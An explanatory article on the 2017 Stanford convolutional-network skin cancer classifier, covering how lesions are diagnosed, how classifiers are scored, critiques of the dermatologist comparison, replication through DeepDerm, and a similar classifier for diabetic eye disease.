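# Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with convolutional networks, and its influence on medical imaging

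## How skin cancer is diagnosed and how a classifier is scored

Automated skin cancer classification is the use of software to estimate, from a picture of a spot on the skin, whether the spot is cancer. Engineers have worked on the problem since the late 1980s. The best-known result came from a Stanford University team in January 2017. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, published in *Nature*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) reported that a program trained on 129,450 images matched at least 21 dermatologists at telling malignant spots from benign ones. Their method was easy to copy. They took a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs, retrained it on labelled medical images, and compared its answers with those of specialists on images it had never seen. Other researchers applied the same method to images of the eye and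 the chest, or studied whether the skin cancer result would hold in other clinics, for other patients, and against doctors examining patients in person.

### From a spot to a diagnosis

Doctors call any abnormal patch of skin a lesion, and most lesions are harmless. Melanoma, a cancer of the cells that make the skin's pigment, is the most dangerous of the common harmful ones. Melanomas are fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but cause about 75% of skin cancer deaths, according to Esteva and colleagues. A nevus, or common mole, is a benign growth of the same cells, and an early melanoma can look just like one.

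Far more people get a keratinocyte carcinoma, a cancer of the cells that make up most of the skin's outer layer. There are two main kinds. Basal cell carcinoma usually stays where it started, though it can destroy the tissue around it. Squamous cell carcinoma is riskier because some of these tumours spread. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for both kinds, the doctor more often has to work out what the growth is and how deep it goes than act quickly against a fast-moving, deadly cancer. Seborrheic keratosis is a benign growth that can look like either cancer. It does not usually need a specialist, but *Primary Care Skin Lesion Referrals Assessed via Teledermatology* found that family doctors still send people to hospital with it.

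Diagnosis starts with a naked-eye examination. Doctors and patients look for the ABCDE signs of melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a diameter of 6 mm or more, and evolution, or recent change. *Advances in melanoma* estimates that the examination is only about 65% accurate even with these signs. In Britain the family doctor usually makes this first check. Cancer Research UK's guide for family doctors, *managing suspected skin cancer*, recommends a weighted seven-point checklist for deciding which pigmented lesions need an urgent referral.

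The doctor then examines the lesion with a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier with its own light. It usually enlarges the lesion ten times, and its polarized light makes the outermost layer of skin translucent, so the doctor can see pigment patterns and blood vessels below the surface. NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, tells hospitals to have trained staff examine every referred pigmented lesion this way. The dermatoscope greatly improves the detection of some cancers. *From the Cochrane Library*, a digest of a review of 24 studies, reports that doctors examining patients in person catch an estimated 93% of basal cell carcinomas with the dermatoscope and 79% without it, at the same rate of false alarms. A photograph taken through the device is called a dermoscopic image, and an ordinary close-up, such as one taken with a phone, is called a clinical image. A classifier can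 do well on one kind and badly on the other.

If the doctor still suspects cancer, the next step is a biopsy. For a suspected melanoma, Stanford Health Care's *melanoma biopsy* recommends cutting out the whole lesion so that the pathologist, the doctor who examines tissue under a microscope, sees all of the tumour. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis, and researchers call an image biopsy-proven when its label is based on such a diagnosis.

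A pathologist's diagnosis is the best standard available, but it is less certain than the word "proven" suggests. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, had eight expert pathologists independently review slides of 792 suspicious lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on 424 of them (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 90.9%. They disagreed mostly about early disease. Of the 73 melanomas that had not yet grown into the deeper skin, all eight agreed on ten. Any classifier trained or tested on such labels inherits this disagreement, most of it for the early melanomas that doctors most want to catch.

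The German lesions also include both kinds of error a doctor can make before a biopsy. In 134 cases the dermatologist suspected melanoma and the hospital's pathologist ruled it out. In 42 cases the dermatologist's leading diagnosis was something else, and the pathologist found melanoma only because the lesion was biopsied anyway.

These errors are not equally serious. Removing a harmless mole leaves the patient with a small wound and takes some of the health service's time and money, while a missed melanoma keeps growing. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, the US government's cancer figures, reports five-year survival, relative to people without the disease, of 100% for melanoma that is still in one place, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes and 34% once it has spread further. Treatment also becomes more expensive, rising from $4,648 for the earliest stage to about $159,808 for the last,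 according to *Comparative Analysis of Diagnostic Techniques for Melanoma Detection*. So a sensible doctor accepts a fair number of unnecessary excisions for each melanoma found. The acceptable number depends on a judgement about patients and budgets, and every classifier's settings reflect such a judgement.

### From hand-made features to convolutional networks

The first programs for this task copied the dermatologist's checklist. Madooei and Drew (2016), in *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images*, describe the usual four steps. The software cleaned up the picture, for instance by removing hairs and ruler marks, and traced the lesion's border. It then computed features, which are numerical measurements of the lesion that an engineer had chosen in advance, and passed them to a standard statistical classifier. To measure asymmetry,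 for example, one program folded the lesion's outline along its main axis and divided the area where the halves failed to overlap by the area of the whole lesion.

This approach had a weakness at each step. If the program traced the border badly, every feature that depended on the border was also wrong. *Skin Cancer Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Brinker, Hekler and colleagues, 2018) singles out this problem. The datasets were also tiny. Two of the colour-asymmetry studies in Madooei and Drew's survey used 177 and 459 images. *Computer-aided dermoscopy for diagnosis of melanoma* (Barzegari, Ghaninezhad and colleagues, 2005) tested a commercial system on 122 lesions, of which only six were melanomas, so a single melanoma changes the detection rate by about 17 percentage points.

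A convolutional neural network (CNN) does not need an engineer to list the features it should look for. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, with three numbers per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The network scans this grid with filters, which are small grids of weights, perhaps three by three. It places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products, then repeats this across the whole image. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as a dark-to-light edge, so the output is a map of where that pattern occurs.

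A layer of the network applies many filters and produces many maps. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns. Between layers, the network pools the maps by replacing each small group of neighbouring values with a single value, which makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. After many layers, a final layer turns the last maps into one score per diagnosis. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

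The weights start out random, so the network's probabilities are useless at first. The training program shows the network a labelled image, checks how much probability it gave to the correct label, and uses a calculation called backpropagation to find whether a slightly larger or smaller value of each weight would have given more. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and moves on to the next images, many thousands of times over. The program contains no description of what a melanoma looks like. Du‐Harpur, Watt and colleagues (2020), in *What is AI?*, note that the network's filters could in principle come to match the signs dermatologists use, such as a blue-grey veil over the lesion, but that in practice they probably differ. Training adjusts the weights only to fit the labelled images, and nothing in the procedure ties them to the disease itself.

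A network of this kind has millions of weights, and a few thousand medical images are too few to set them. A network trained on only those images will overfit, doing well on images from the same source and poorly on others. Researchers avoid this with transfer learning. They start from a network already trained on a huge collection of everyday photographs, commonly ImageNet. Esteva and colleagues' network had learned 1,000 categories of object from about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. The researchers replace the last layer, which is specific to the original categories, with a new one for skin diseases, and continue training on skin images. Brinker and colleagues explain that this works because the front layers detect general features such as edges and blobs of colour, which are as useful on skin as anywhere, and only the back layers specialize.

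Researchers can either freeze the front layers and adjust the rest, or fine-tune every layer. Brinker and colleagues describe a test on 379 dermoscopic images in which Lopez and colleagues compared both options with training from scratch. The fine-tuned version did best, with 81.33% accuracy. Esteva and colleagues also fine-tuned all layers. All 25 teams in a 2016 contest on dermoscopic images had already used CNNs. Esteva and colleagues' advance was mainly in the amount of data, since earlier skin studies had typically used fewer than a thousand images.

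### Sensitivity, specificity and the threshold

To score a classifier, researchers compare its predictions with the pathologist's diagnoses and count four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a cancer that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a cancer that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a benign lesion that it does not flag, and a false positive (FP) is a benign lesion that it flags. The usual measures of performance are ratios of these counts.

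| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of cancers that the test flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of benign lesions that the test clears |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged lesions that are cancer |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | Share of cleared lesions that are benign |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all lesions | Share of all answers that are right |

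Plain accuracy is misleading when cancers are rare. If 5% of lesions are malignant, a program that labels every lesion benign is 95% accurate but detects no cancers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so the same program scores 50%. The same average can be taken over more than two diagnoses, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

For each lesion, the CNN produces a probability of malignancy, and the software flags every lesion whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. A low threshold catches nearly all the melanomas but also flags many moles, and raising it flags fewer moles but misses more melanomas. Plotting sensitivity against specificity for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under that curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is also the chance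 that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen benign lesion. It doesn't describe performance at any single threshold, but a clinic has to choose one, and two classifiers with the same AUC can differ considerably at the high sensitivity a melanoma clinic would want.

A doctor who answers "biopsy" or "reassure" for each image has one sensitivity and one specificity, which appear as a single point on the same plot. If the point lies below the classifier's curve, the classifier would do better on both measures at some threshold. Pham and colleagues quote a 2025 analysis of 100 studies that gives typical values for melanoma. Experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy reached a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3%. Primary care physicians reached 49.5% and 91.3%, so they missed about half the melanomas but raised few false alarms, much like a classifier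 with a high threshold. Inexperienced dermatologists, at 78.0% and 69.5%, did worse than experienced ones on both measures. A different threshold can't explain that, so they were less able to tell the lesions apart.

### The same test in two clinics

Sensitivity is measured only on cancers, and specificity only on benign lesions. A patient with a flagged mole wants to know how likely it is to be cancer, which depends on how common cancer is among the people tested. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% could assess 1,000 lesions in a clinic where 50 of them are cancer, then 1,000 in a collection where 500 are.

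| | 50 cancers in 1,000 | 500 cancers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 47.5 | 475 |
| Cancers missed | 2.5 | 25 |
| False alarms | 190 | 100 |
| Benign lesions cleared | 760 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 83% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.7% | 94% |

(The half-lesions are averages.) In the clinic, one flagged lesion in five is cancer. In the collection it is more than four in five. The software is identical in both columns, and only the mix of lesions has changed. The negative predictive value moves the other way. A "benign" result is wrong about once in 300 times in the clinic and about once in 17 in the collection, which matters a great deal if the result is to send a patient home. With p for the share of cancers among the lesions, the general formula is:

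PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The left-hand column is the realistic one for a referral clinic. *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics* explains that English statistics report the PPV of urgent referrals as the "conversion rate", the share that end in a cancer diagnosis. For skin, the rate was between 6.5% and 8.5% from 2009 to 2021, according to the *Response* by evaluators of DERM, a classifier used in English hospitals, to a commentary on their work. This rate includes melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and rare cancers but not basal cell carcinoma, so the share of referrals that end in a diagnosis of any skin cancer is higher. Test collections look more like the right-hand column. In one of the comparisons by Esteva and colleagues, 65 of the 135 images showed a cancer.

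Such comparisons are reader studies, in which doctors and a classifier judge the same stored images. They are cheap and allow a controlled comparison, but the doctors don't have the patient's history or a view of the rest of the skin, which they would normally use. A prospective study enrols patients first and tests the classifier on images that staff take during care, so the test includes blurred photographs and unusual diagnoses.

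Moving a classifier from stored images to a clinic usually brings dataset shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. The camera, hospital, patients' skin tones or doctors' referral habits may differ. A change in the proportion of cancers is also a shift, and it alters the predictive values even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity often change too. For example, the benign lesions in a biopsy-proven collection worried a doctor enough to be biopsied, while a clinic also sees many that never worried anyone.

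## The 2017 Stanford study: data, training and the test against dermatologists

### The images and their labels

No single archive of skin images was large enough to train a network, so Esteva and colleagues combined photographs from 18 clinician-curated, open-access online repositories with images from Stanford's hospital. Brett Kuprel, who led the work with Andre Esteva, recalled in Stanford News' *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer* (2017) that the labels were in several languages, including German, Arabic and Latin. The engineers translated the labels and then worked with Stanford dermatologists to sort the diseases.

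The final dataset contained 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases. Only 3,374 of the images, fewer than 3%, were dermoscopic. The rest were ordinary clinical images that varied widely in angle, zoom and lighting. Earlier programs had worked mostly on dermoscopic images or microscope slides, which look much the same from one clinic to the next. Esteva and colleagues argued that training on a very large number of varied photographs would make a network robust to similar variation in the photographs people take with their phones.

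The labels varied in quality too. Dermatologists had labelled the pictures in the online repositories, sometimes without a biopsy to confirm the diagnosis. Three other sources held biopsy-proven images: Stanford's hospital, the University of Edinburgh's Dermofit Image Library, and the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The ISIC images showed only melanocytic lesions (growths of the pigment-making cells), and their labels gave only "malignant" or "benign", while the Edinburgh and Stanford labels named the disease.

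The team set aside 1,942 biopsy-proven images for the final test. They used the other 127,463 for training and for validation, the checks that developers run while they are still building a model. (The two numbers add up to 129,405, which is 45 short of the stated total. The paper doesn't account for the difference.)

The collection often held several photographs of one lesion from different angles, or of similar lesions on one person. If one such photograph is in the training set and another is in the validation set, a network can score well by recognizing the similarity, even if it would fail on a new patient. The team therefore looked for related images by comparing the EXIF data that cameras store in each file, using information supplied by each repository, and running the images through a CNN to find pairs with nearly the same internal descriptions.

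They then linked any two images that seemed related and randomly assigned each whole cluster of linked images to either training or validation. For example, if image A resembles B, and B shares a patient with C, all three stay together, even though nothing links A to C directly.

Esteva and colleagues report that no lesion appears in both the test sets and the training data, which rules out the most direct form of data leakage. Their description of the three archives behind the test images as independent is harder to accept, because they also list those archives as sources for the whole dataset. The collection held 3,374 dermoscopic images and the test used 1,010, so more than 2,300 remained for training and validation, and the paper doesn't give their origin. The table of studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* classes the test as internal,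 the category for tests on images from a model's own sources. Such a test can't show how well a classifier would perform in a hospital that contributed nothing to its training.

### From 2,032 diseases to 757 training classes

The Stanford dermatologists arranged the 2,032 diseases in a tree. They started with the individual diseases as leaves, merged those that looked alike and behaved alike in the clinic, then merged the groups until everything was connected. The top level had three classes: benign lesions, malignant lesions, and non-neoplastic conditions, which are not growths (a rash, for instance). The level below had nine groups, each containing diseases that doctors treat in similar ways.

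The team then had to decide which labels to train on. With all 2,032 diseases as separate classes, each class would have had only about 63 images on average, too few for most of them to be learnable. With only three classes, a pink lump and a flat black patch might both be "malignant", and the network would get no credit for telling them apart. Very large classes also pull a network towards predicting them. Esteva and colleagues wanted classes between these extremes, and they wrote a short recursive procedure to find them:

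1. Start at the top of the tree.
2. Count the images under the current node, including those of all its descendants.
3. If there are fewer than 1,000, make the whole branch one training class and stop there.
4. Otherwise, move to each of the node's children and repeat from step 2.

Suppose the melanoma branch holds 2,600 images (all numbers here are invented). That is too many for one class, so the procedure moves down to its three child branches. Amelanotic melanoma, which has little or no pigment, has 300 images and becomes a class, as does lentigo melanoma, with 800. The third branch has 1,500, so the procedure goes down again and splits it into classes of 900 and 600. A separate branch of twenty rare benign growths, with 700 images in total, becomes a single class. The tree keeps similar diseases together, so even the images in a mixed class like this one look somewhat alike.

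With the limit at 1,000 images per class, the procedure produced 757 classes. Esteva and colleagues write that it keeps the average class slightly smaller than the limit, but 127,463 images divided among 757 classes is only about 168 per class. Most classes were evidently well under the limit, probably because a branch slightly over it can split into many small ones.

The published pseudocode, read literally, also drops the images of any single disease that has 1,000 or more. The procedure doesn't make such a disease a class, and the disease has no children to divide it into. Perhaps no disease in the collection was that common, or perhaps the team's actual program handled the case.

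The network's output is one probability for each of the 757 classes, which is more detail than a doctor needs. To get the probability of a broader category, the program adds up the probabilities of the classes beneath it:

P(u) = Σ P(v), summed over the children v of node u

The paper illustrates this with a small tree in which seven training classes sit under "benign". Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, which add up to a 0.6 probability that the lesion is benign. No single benign class exceeds 0.3, so a system that reported only its most probable disease would give an uncertain answer, even though the lesion is more likely benign than not.

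### The training recipe

The team fine-tuned every layer of Inception v3, a convolutional network that Google had designed for everyday photographs. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, where its five most probable labels included the correct one 93.33% of the time.

The program first shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception v3 expects. That is about 89,000 pixels, compared with 12 million in a typical phone photograph, so a lot of fine detail was lost. It then augmented the training images, making altered copies to keep the network from learning accidental features of the originals. It rotated each image by a random angle between 0° and 359°, cropped out the largest upright rectangle that fitted inside the rotated image, and flipped the result vertically half the time. With 360 possible angles, each with or without a flip, every image had 720 possible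 versions. These changes suit skin images because rotating or mirroring a mole doesn't change what it is.

The team started with a learning rate of 0.001 for all layers and divided it by 16 after every 30 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights. They updated the weights with RMSProp, a standard method that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients.

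This training procedure was ordinary even in 2017, and Esteva and colleagues considered data the main constraint on their method. Later work suggests that the procedure mattered too. In *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* (2019), Brinker, Hekler and colleagues trained a network only on public dermoscopic images. They adjusted the new last layer alone for three epochs, then fine-tuned the rest with different learning rates for different layers, and raised the rate abruptly from time to time so that training wouldn't settle too early. They measured average precision, which summarizes, over all thresholds, what share of the flagged lesions are cancers. On 379 images from a 2016 contest, their network scored 0.709, compared with 0.637 for the contest's winner. When they left out the separate training of the last layer and used one learning rate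 throughout, as the Stanford team had, their network scored only about 0.60.

### Accuracy on three and nine classes

Before comparing the network with 21 dermatologists, the Stanford team ran a broader and rougher check. They split the 127,463 training and validation images into nine parts, trained the network on eight and tested it on the ninth, repeating this so that each part was the test set once. The network had to sort the images first into the three top classes of the tree, then into the nine groups below. Two dermatologists did the same with 180 images for each task. The scores are balanced accuracies, and the ± figures show how much the network's scores varied over the nine runs.

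| | Three classes | Nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Dermatologist 1 | 65.6% | 53.3% |
| Dermatologist 2 | 66.0% | 55.0% |
| Network trained directly on the broad classes | 69.4 ± 0.8% | 48.9 ± 1.9% |
| Network trained on the 757 fine classes | 72.1 ± 0.9% | 55.4 ± 1.7% |

Training on the 757 classes added 2.7 percentage points of accuracy in the three-class task and 6.5 in the nine-class task. The second gain matters more, because without it the network would have scored below both dermatologists on nine classes. The comparison changed only one part of the method and kept the images and architecture the same, so it provides some of the clearest evidence in the paper.

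The comparison with the doctors is much weaker. A score near 55% on 180 images has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the network's 0.4-point lead over the better dermatologist on nine classes is not meaningful. Its six-point lead on three classes is borderline. Only two doctors took part, and the labels came from other dermatologists, not necessarily from biopsies, so a doctor's "error" may just be a disagreement with a colleague. Esteva and colleagues call this measure inconclusive, but offer it as a sign that the network had learned something relevant.

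The network and the two dermatologists often confused melanomas with benign melanocytic lesions, and the dermatologists leaned towards calling these lesions malignant. All three also put many images of other diseases into the inflammatory group, which varies widely in appearance. Malignant tumours of the deeper skin were hard for all three to classify because they look like little more than a lump on the surface.

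The team also investigated how the network reached its answers. They took the 2,048 numbers that the last hidden layer produces for each image and reduced them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together. For the 932 biopsy-proven photographs, melanomas and nevi formed separate clusters, and the carcinomas were well away from the seborrheic keratoses. The team also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that would most change the network's error if altered. In nine example images, the marked pixels were mostly on the lesion. Nine examples are too few to rule out that the network relied on irrelevant features, though, and members of the team later reported that rulers in the images had influenced their classifier.

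### The test against dermatologists

In the main test, a single network classified three sets of images, all biopsy-proven, with two possible diagnoses in each set. The first set showed epidermal lesions, which grow from the skin's outer layer, and the choice was between keratinocyte carcinoma and seborrheic keratosis. The second contained photographs of melanocytic lesions, and the choice was between melanoma and nevus. The third contained dermoscopic images of melanocytic lesions, with the same two diagnoses.

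Board-certified dermatologists from Stanford, the University of Pennsylvania, Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of Iowa took the tests. For each image, they chose whether to biopsy or treat the lesion, or to reassure the patient. The number of doctors varied between tests, which is why the paper reports "at least 21". The AUCs below are from the 2018 review by Brinker and colleagues and were calculated on the full test sets, of which the doctors saw only a sample.

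| | Carcinoma, photographs | Melanoma, photographs | Melanoma, dermoscopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 25 | 22 | 21 |
| Images they judged | 135 | 130 | 111 |
| Malignant / benign | 65 / 70 | 33 / 97 | 71 / 40 |
| Full test set | 707 | 225 | 1,010 |
| Malignant / benign | 450 / 257 | 58 / 167 | 88 / 922 |
| AUC on the full set | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

On the smaller sets that the doctors judged, the network's AUC was above 0.91 in every test and within 0.03 of its value on the full set. Most doctors' points lay below the network's curve, so the network would have beaten each of those doctors at some threshold. The doctors' average point also fell below the curve in each test, although averaging slightly understates their performance.

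Esteva and colleagues repeated the analysis, asking instead whether the lesion was malignant or benign. They considered this question less natural because a doctor in the clinic has to decide whether to act. The results were similar. The network performed slightly more than one standard deviation above the average dermatologist on the epidermal images, and slightly less than one above on both melanoma sets. The standard deviation measures the spread among the dermatologists, so a fair number of them did as well as the network or better. The paper's abstract describes the network as on par with "all tested experts", while the text under the main figure says only that most of them fell below the network's curve. Stanford's web page for the project, *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer*, says the system "achieves the accuracy of board-certified dermatologists".

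### How far the comparison reaches

The largest caveat is that the researchers knew in advance whether each test contained melanocytic or epidermal images, so they counted only the network's probabilities for training classes in that branch of the tree.

Suppose the network's output for a photograph of a melanoma is 85% for inflammatory conditions, 8% for the melanoma classes, 2% for the nevus classes, and 5% for everything else. That is a badly wrong diagnosis, but the melanoma test discards the 85% and the 5% and compares only the 8% with the 2%. If the program rescales these to add up to 1 (the paper doesn't spell this out), the probability of melanoma becomes 80% and the answer counts as correct. The nine-class task included all the classes, and the inflammatory group was one of the most common wrong answers. The main test therefore excluded one of the network's most frequent mistakes.

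The paper doesn't report whether the dermatologists knew that the images in a set could only be melanomas or nevi. If they didn't, a doctor who mistook a melanoma for inflammation and chose to reassure the patient was marked wrong for a mistake the network could not make. If they did know, the comparison was fair but narrower than diagnosis in a clinic, where a patient's spot could be almost any disease in the tree. The tests never required telling melanoma from seborrheic keratosis, for example, although the two can look alike and doctors do confuse them.

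A network's scores also depend on which lesions count as malignant, and there is more than one acceptable way to decide this. The paper's list of epidermal lesions includes actinic keratosis, a rough patch that can develop into squamous cell carcinoma. Seborrheic keratosis is the only benign diagnosis on that list, so the actinic keratoses presumably counted as malignant. In a later Stanford test collection, actinic keratosis counts as benign.

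The photographic melanoma test, which of the three was closest to a person checking a mole with a phone, had only 33 melanomas, so each miss lowers sensitivity by about three percentage points. If a classifier caught 30 of the 33, its measured sensitivity would be 91%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. The dermatologists' scores are also uncertain. A dermatologist who really detects 80% of melanomas could, by luck alone, score anywhere between about 66% and 94% on 33 of them. One doctor's position above or below the classifier's curve is therefore weak evidence of that doctor's skill. The position of most of the 22 points below the curve is better evidence of how dermatologists compare with the classifier, but the doctors all judged the same 33 melanomas, so an unusual batch would have affected all their scores.

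Esteva and colleagues justify the size of their test sets by the standards of the ImageNet contest, which has 50 to 100 images per class. The full photographic set meets that standard with 58 melanomas, but the doctors saw only 33. The standard is also lenient for this purpose. An ImageNet score is an average over 1,000 classes, so chance in one class has little effect on it, whereas here the result is the score for a single class.

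The paper also gives an incomplete account of how the doctors' images were chosen. It describes a random draw of 140 images from each full set, after which a dermatologist who was not taking the test removed those with too low a resolution. But only 9% of the full dermoscopic set was melanoma, so a random draw of 140 would have contained about 12 melanomas. The doctors' set had 71 of the 88 available, so the selection must have favoured melanomas in some way the paper doesn't describe. This need not bias the comparison, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of cases. However, Esteva and colleagues treat the close match between the AUCs on the doctors' sets and the full sets as validation, and the overlap between the sets weakens that evidence. Each full set contains the doctors' set, and for dermoscopy four-fifths of the melanomas are the same pictures.

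Image quality also differed from practice. The team removed blurry and distant photographs from the validation and test sets but kept them for training. A resolution check then cut the doctors' sets from 140 images to 135, 130 and 111, because the doctors wanted larger pictures than the 299 by 299 pixels the network needs. This gave the doctors an advantage, since they saw detail that the network never received. The reported accuracy applies to clear close-ups, and the study did not measure accuracy on dim, shaky photographs that people take of their own skin.

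As in any reader study, the dermatologists saw only images and could not question the patient or touch the lesion. Brinker and colleagues cite a later contest in which dermatologists did better when they had more clinical information. Esteva and colleagues restrict their comparison to images and acknowledge that a dermatologist's diagnosis draws on more than how one lesion looks.

The study also did not fix the network's threshold before the test. A reader of the plot can pick whichever threshold beats a particular doctor after seeing the results, but a clinic has to choose its threshold beforehand, using other images, and accept the resulting sensitivity on its own patients. The study shows that a good threshold existed for these test sets, but not whether anyone could have found it in advance.

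The doctors could not take a history or touch the lesions, which probably made them look worse than they are, and so did averaging their results. Restricting the test to one branch of the tree helped the network, perhaps a lot. The small number of melanomas could have shifted the result in either direction. None of these objections gives a reason to doubt that the network could separate carcinomas from seborrheic keratoses in good photographs about as well as a dermatologist looking at the same photographs. The full test set for that task had 450 malignant lesions and 257 benign ones, and an AUC of 0.96 on that many images is unlikely to be luck. The melanoma claim, which matters most for saving lives, rests on far fewer cancers.

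### Repeating the study

Other researchers could not check the result by running the network, because the team did not release its training data. According to the paper's data statement, the team used the training and validation images with permission and restrictions apply to them, but some data might be available on request if Stanford's hospital agreed. The statement refers readers to the ISIC archive and the Edinburgh library for the test images.

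Brinker and colleagues concluded in 2019 that reproducing or validating the study was impossible, because neither the training nor the test data were public and the Stanford team had not tried its classifier on a public benchmark. This slightly overstates the problem with the test images, many of which came from archives that outsiders can use. The main criticism still holds, since access to the archives doesn't show which images were in the test, and some test images came from Stanford's hospital. Brinker and colleagues' own network had an AUC of 0.85 on the 2016 contest images, and the Stanford network had 0.94 on its dermoscopic set, but these figures don't show which was better because the two networks never ran on the same images.

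The closest thing to a public copy of the 2017 network is DeepDerm, also from Stanford. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) trained it on similar data: ISIC images, two datasets from Stanford's hospital, the Edinburgh library, and open-access images from the web. They used the same Inception v3 architecture, image size, rotations, crops and flips as the 2017 study. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) published a fuller version of the work in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. Roberto Novoa, Justin Ko and Susan Swetter are authors on both this paper and the 2017 study. The model's parameters have been public since June 2022, in *Diverse Dermatology Images (Code)* (2022).

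DeepDerm's AUC on its own test images was 0.88, below the 0.94 to 0.96 of 2017. Its training and testing differed from the original's, so the gap should not be read as a failed replication. DeepDerm learned only two classes, malignant and benign, instead of the 757 fine classes that had helped the original. The researchers also used a different optimizer and a lower learning rate. Their test set was a random fifth of the images from all sources, so it presumably included web pictures without biopsies and diseases that the 2017 tests had left out, which made the test harder and its answers less reliable. Still, 0.88 is a fair indication of how well the general approach works when the model only has to separate malignant from benign lesions and the researchers don't specify which branch of the disease tree each lesion belongs to. On a new set of Stanford images that included more dark skin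 and rare diseases, the same model's AUC was 0.56, barely better than chance.

The 2017 paper doesn't address the skin colour of the patients in its training images. Daneshjou and colleagues describe the training patients for DeepDerm, the reconstruction, as predominantly white, though they couldn't give exact proportions because the images had no skin type labels. The original network drew on much the same sources, so its training patients were very probably predominantly white too.

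### The authors' own caveats

At the end of the 2017 paper, Esteva and colleagues wrote that the method could run on mobile devices and greatly widen access to diagnosis, an idea later tested in phone apps. They expected it to carry over to other specialties that work from images, including ophthalmology, radiology and pathology. They also wrote that further research was needed to evaluate the network in a real clinical setting, on the full range of lesions doctors see in typical practice. The three tests covered a small part of that range, and the study included no patients awaiting a diagnosis.

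Swetter, who runs Stanford's melanoma program, was firmer, telling Stanford News that the algorithm needed "rigorous prospective validation" before doctors or patients used it, and no set of stored images can provide that.

Ko returned to the subject in 2025 as a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning for Skin Image Analysis*, a review by Ohaya, Ogbaudu and colleagues. They write that early research had shown the potential of deep learning in dermatology, but that limitations in the training data had held back its real-world use.

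## The same method in eye and chest imaging, and the models that came after it

The Stanford team expected their method to work in other specialties that rely on images, and in one of them it already had. Two months earlier, Google researchers had published a classifier for diabetic eye disease that they built in almost the same way. The method has five steps, and none of them is specific to skin:

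1. Start from a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Collect a large archive of medical images, often more than 100,000, with a label for each.
3. Fine-tune the network on the archive.
4. Run the network on images held back from training, with more trustworthy labels than the training images have.
5. Plot the network's curve, and mark each doctor who judged the same images as a point.

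### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Most guidelines recommend a yearly check for diabetics with no damage or only mild damage, and closer follow-up once the damage is moderate. Often, a trained person examines a photograph of the retina for signs such as tiny red dots.

Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network to find "referable" disease, defined as moderate or worse damage, or deposits near the centre of the retina that suggest swelling. Like the Stanford team, they used Inception v3 with ImageNet weights. Their archive was almost the same size, with 128,175 photographs from American screening sites and three Indian eye hospitals. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the photographs, with three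 to seven opinions on each. The final classifier averaged the predictions of ten networks.

The team tested the model on two sets of photographs. EyePACS-1 was a random sample from American screening sites, and Messidor-2 came from three French hospitals that had supplied no training images.

| | EyePACS-1 | Messidor-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable photographs | 8,788 | 1,745 |
| Share with referable disease | 7.8% | 14.6% |
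| AUC | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| High-specificity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 90.3% / 98.1% | 87.0% / 98.5% |
| High-sensitivity threshold: sensitivity / specificity | 97.5% / 93.4% | 96.1% / 93.9% |

This test was stricter than the one on skin in three ways. The team chose both thresholds beforehand on the development images, the share of diseased eyes was close to that in real screening, and the French photographs were a true external test. At the high-sensitivity threshold, the software would have missed about 17 of the 683 diseased photographs in EyePACS-1. It would have flagged about 1,200 photographs in all, a little over half of them correctly.

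An earlier program had reached a sensitivity of 96.8% on Messidor-2, but its specificity was only 59.4%, which means about 41 false alarms per 100 healthy photographs. The newer system produced about 6 at nearly the same sensitivity, although the two studies used different reference diagnoses.

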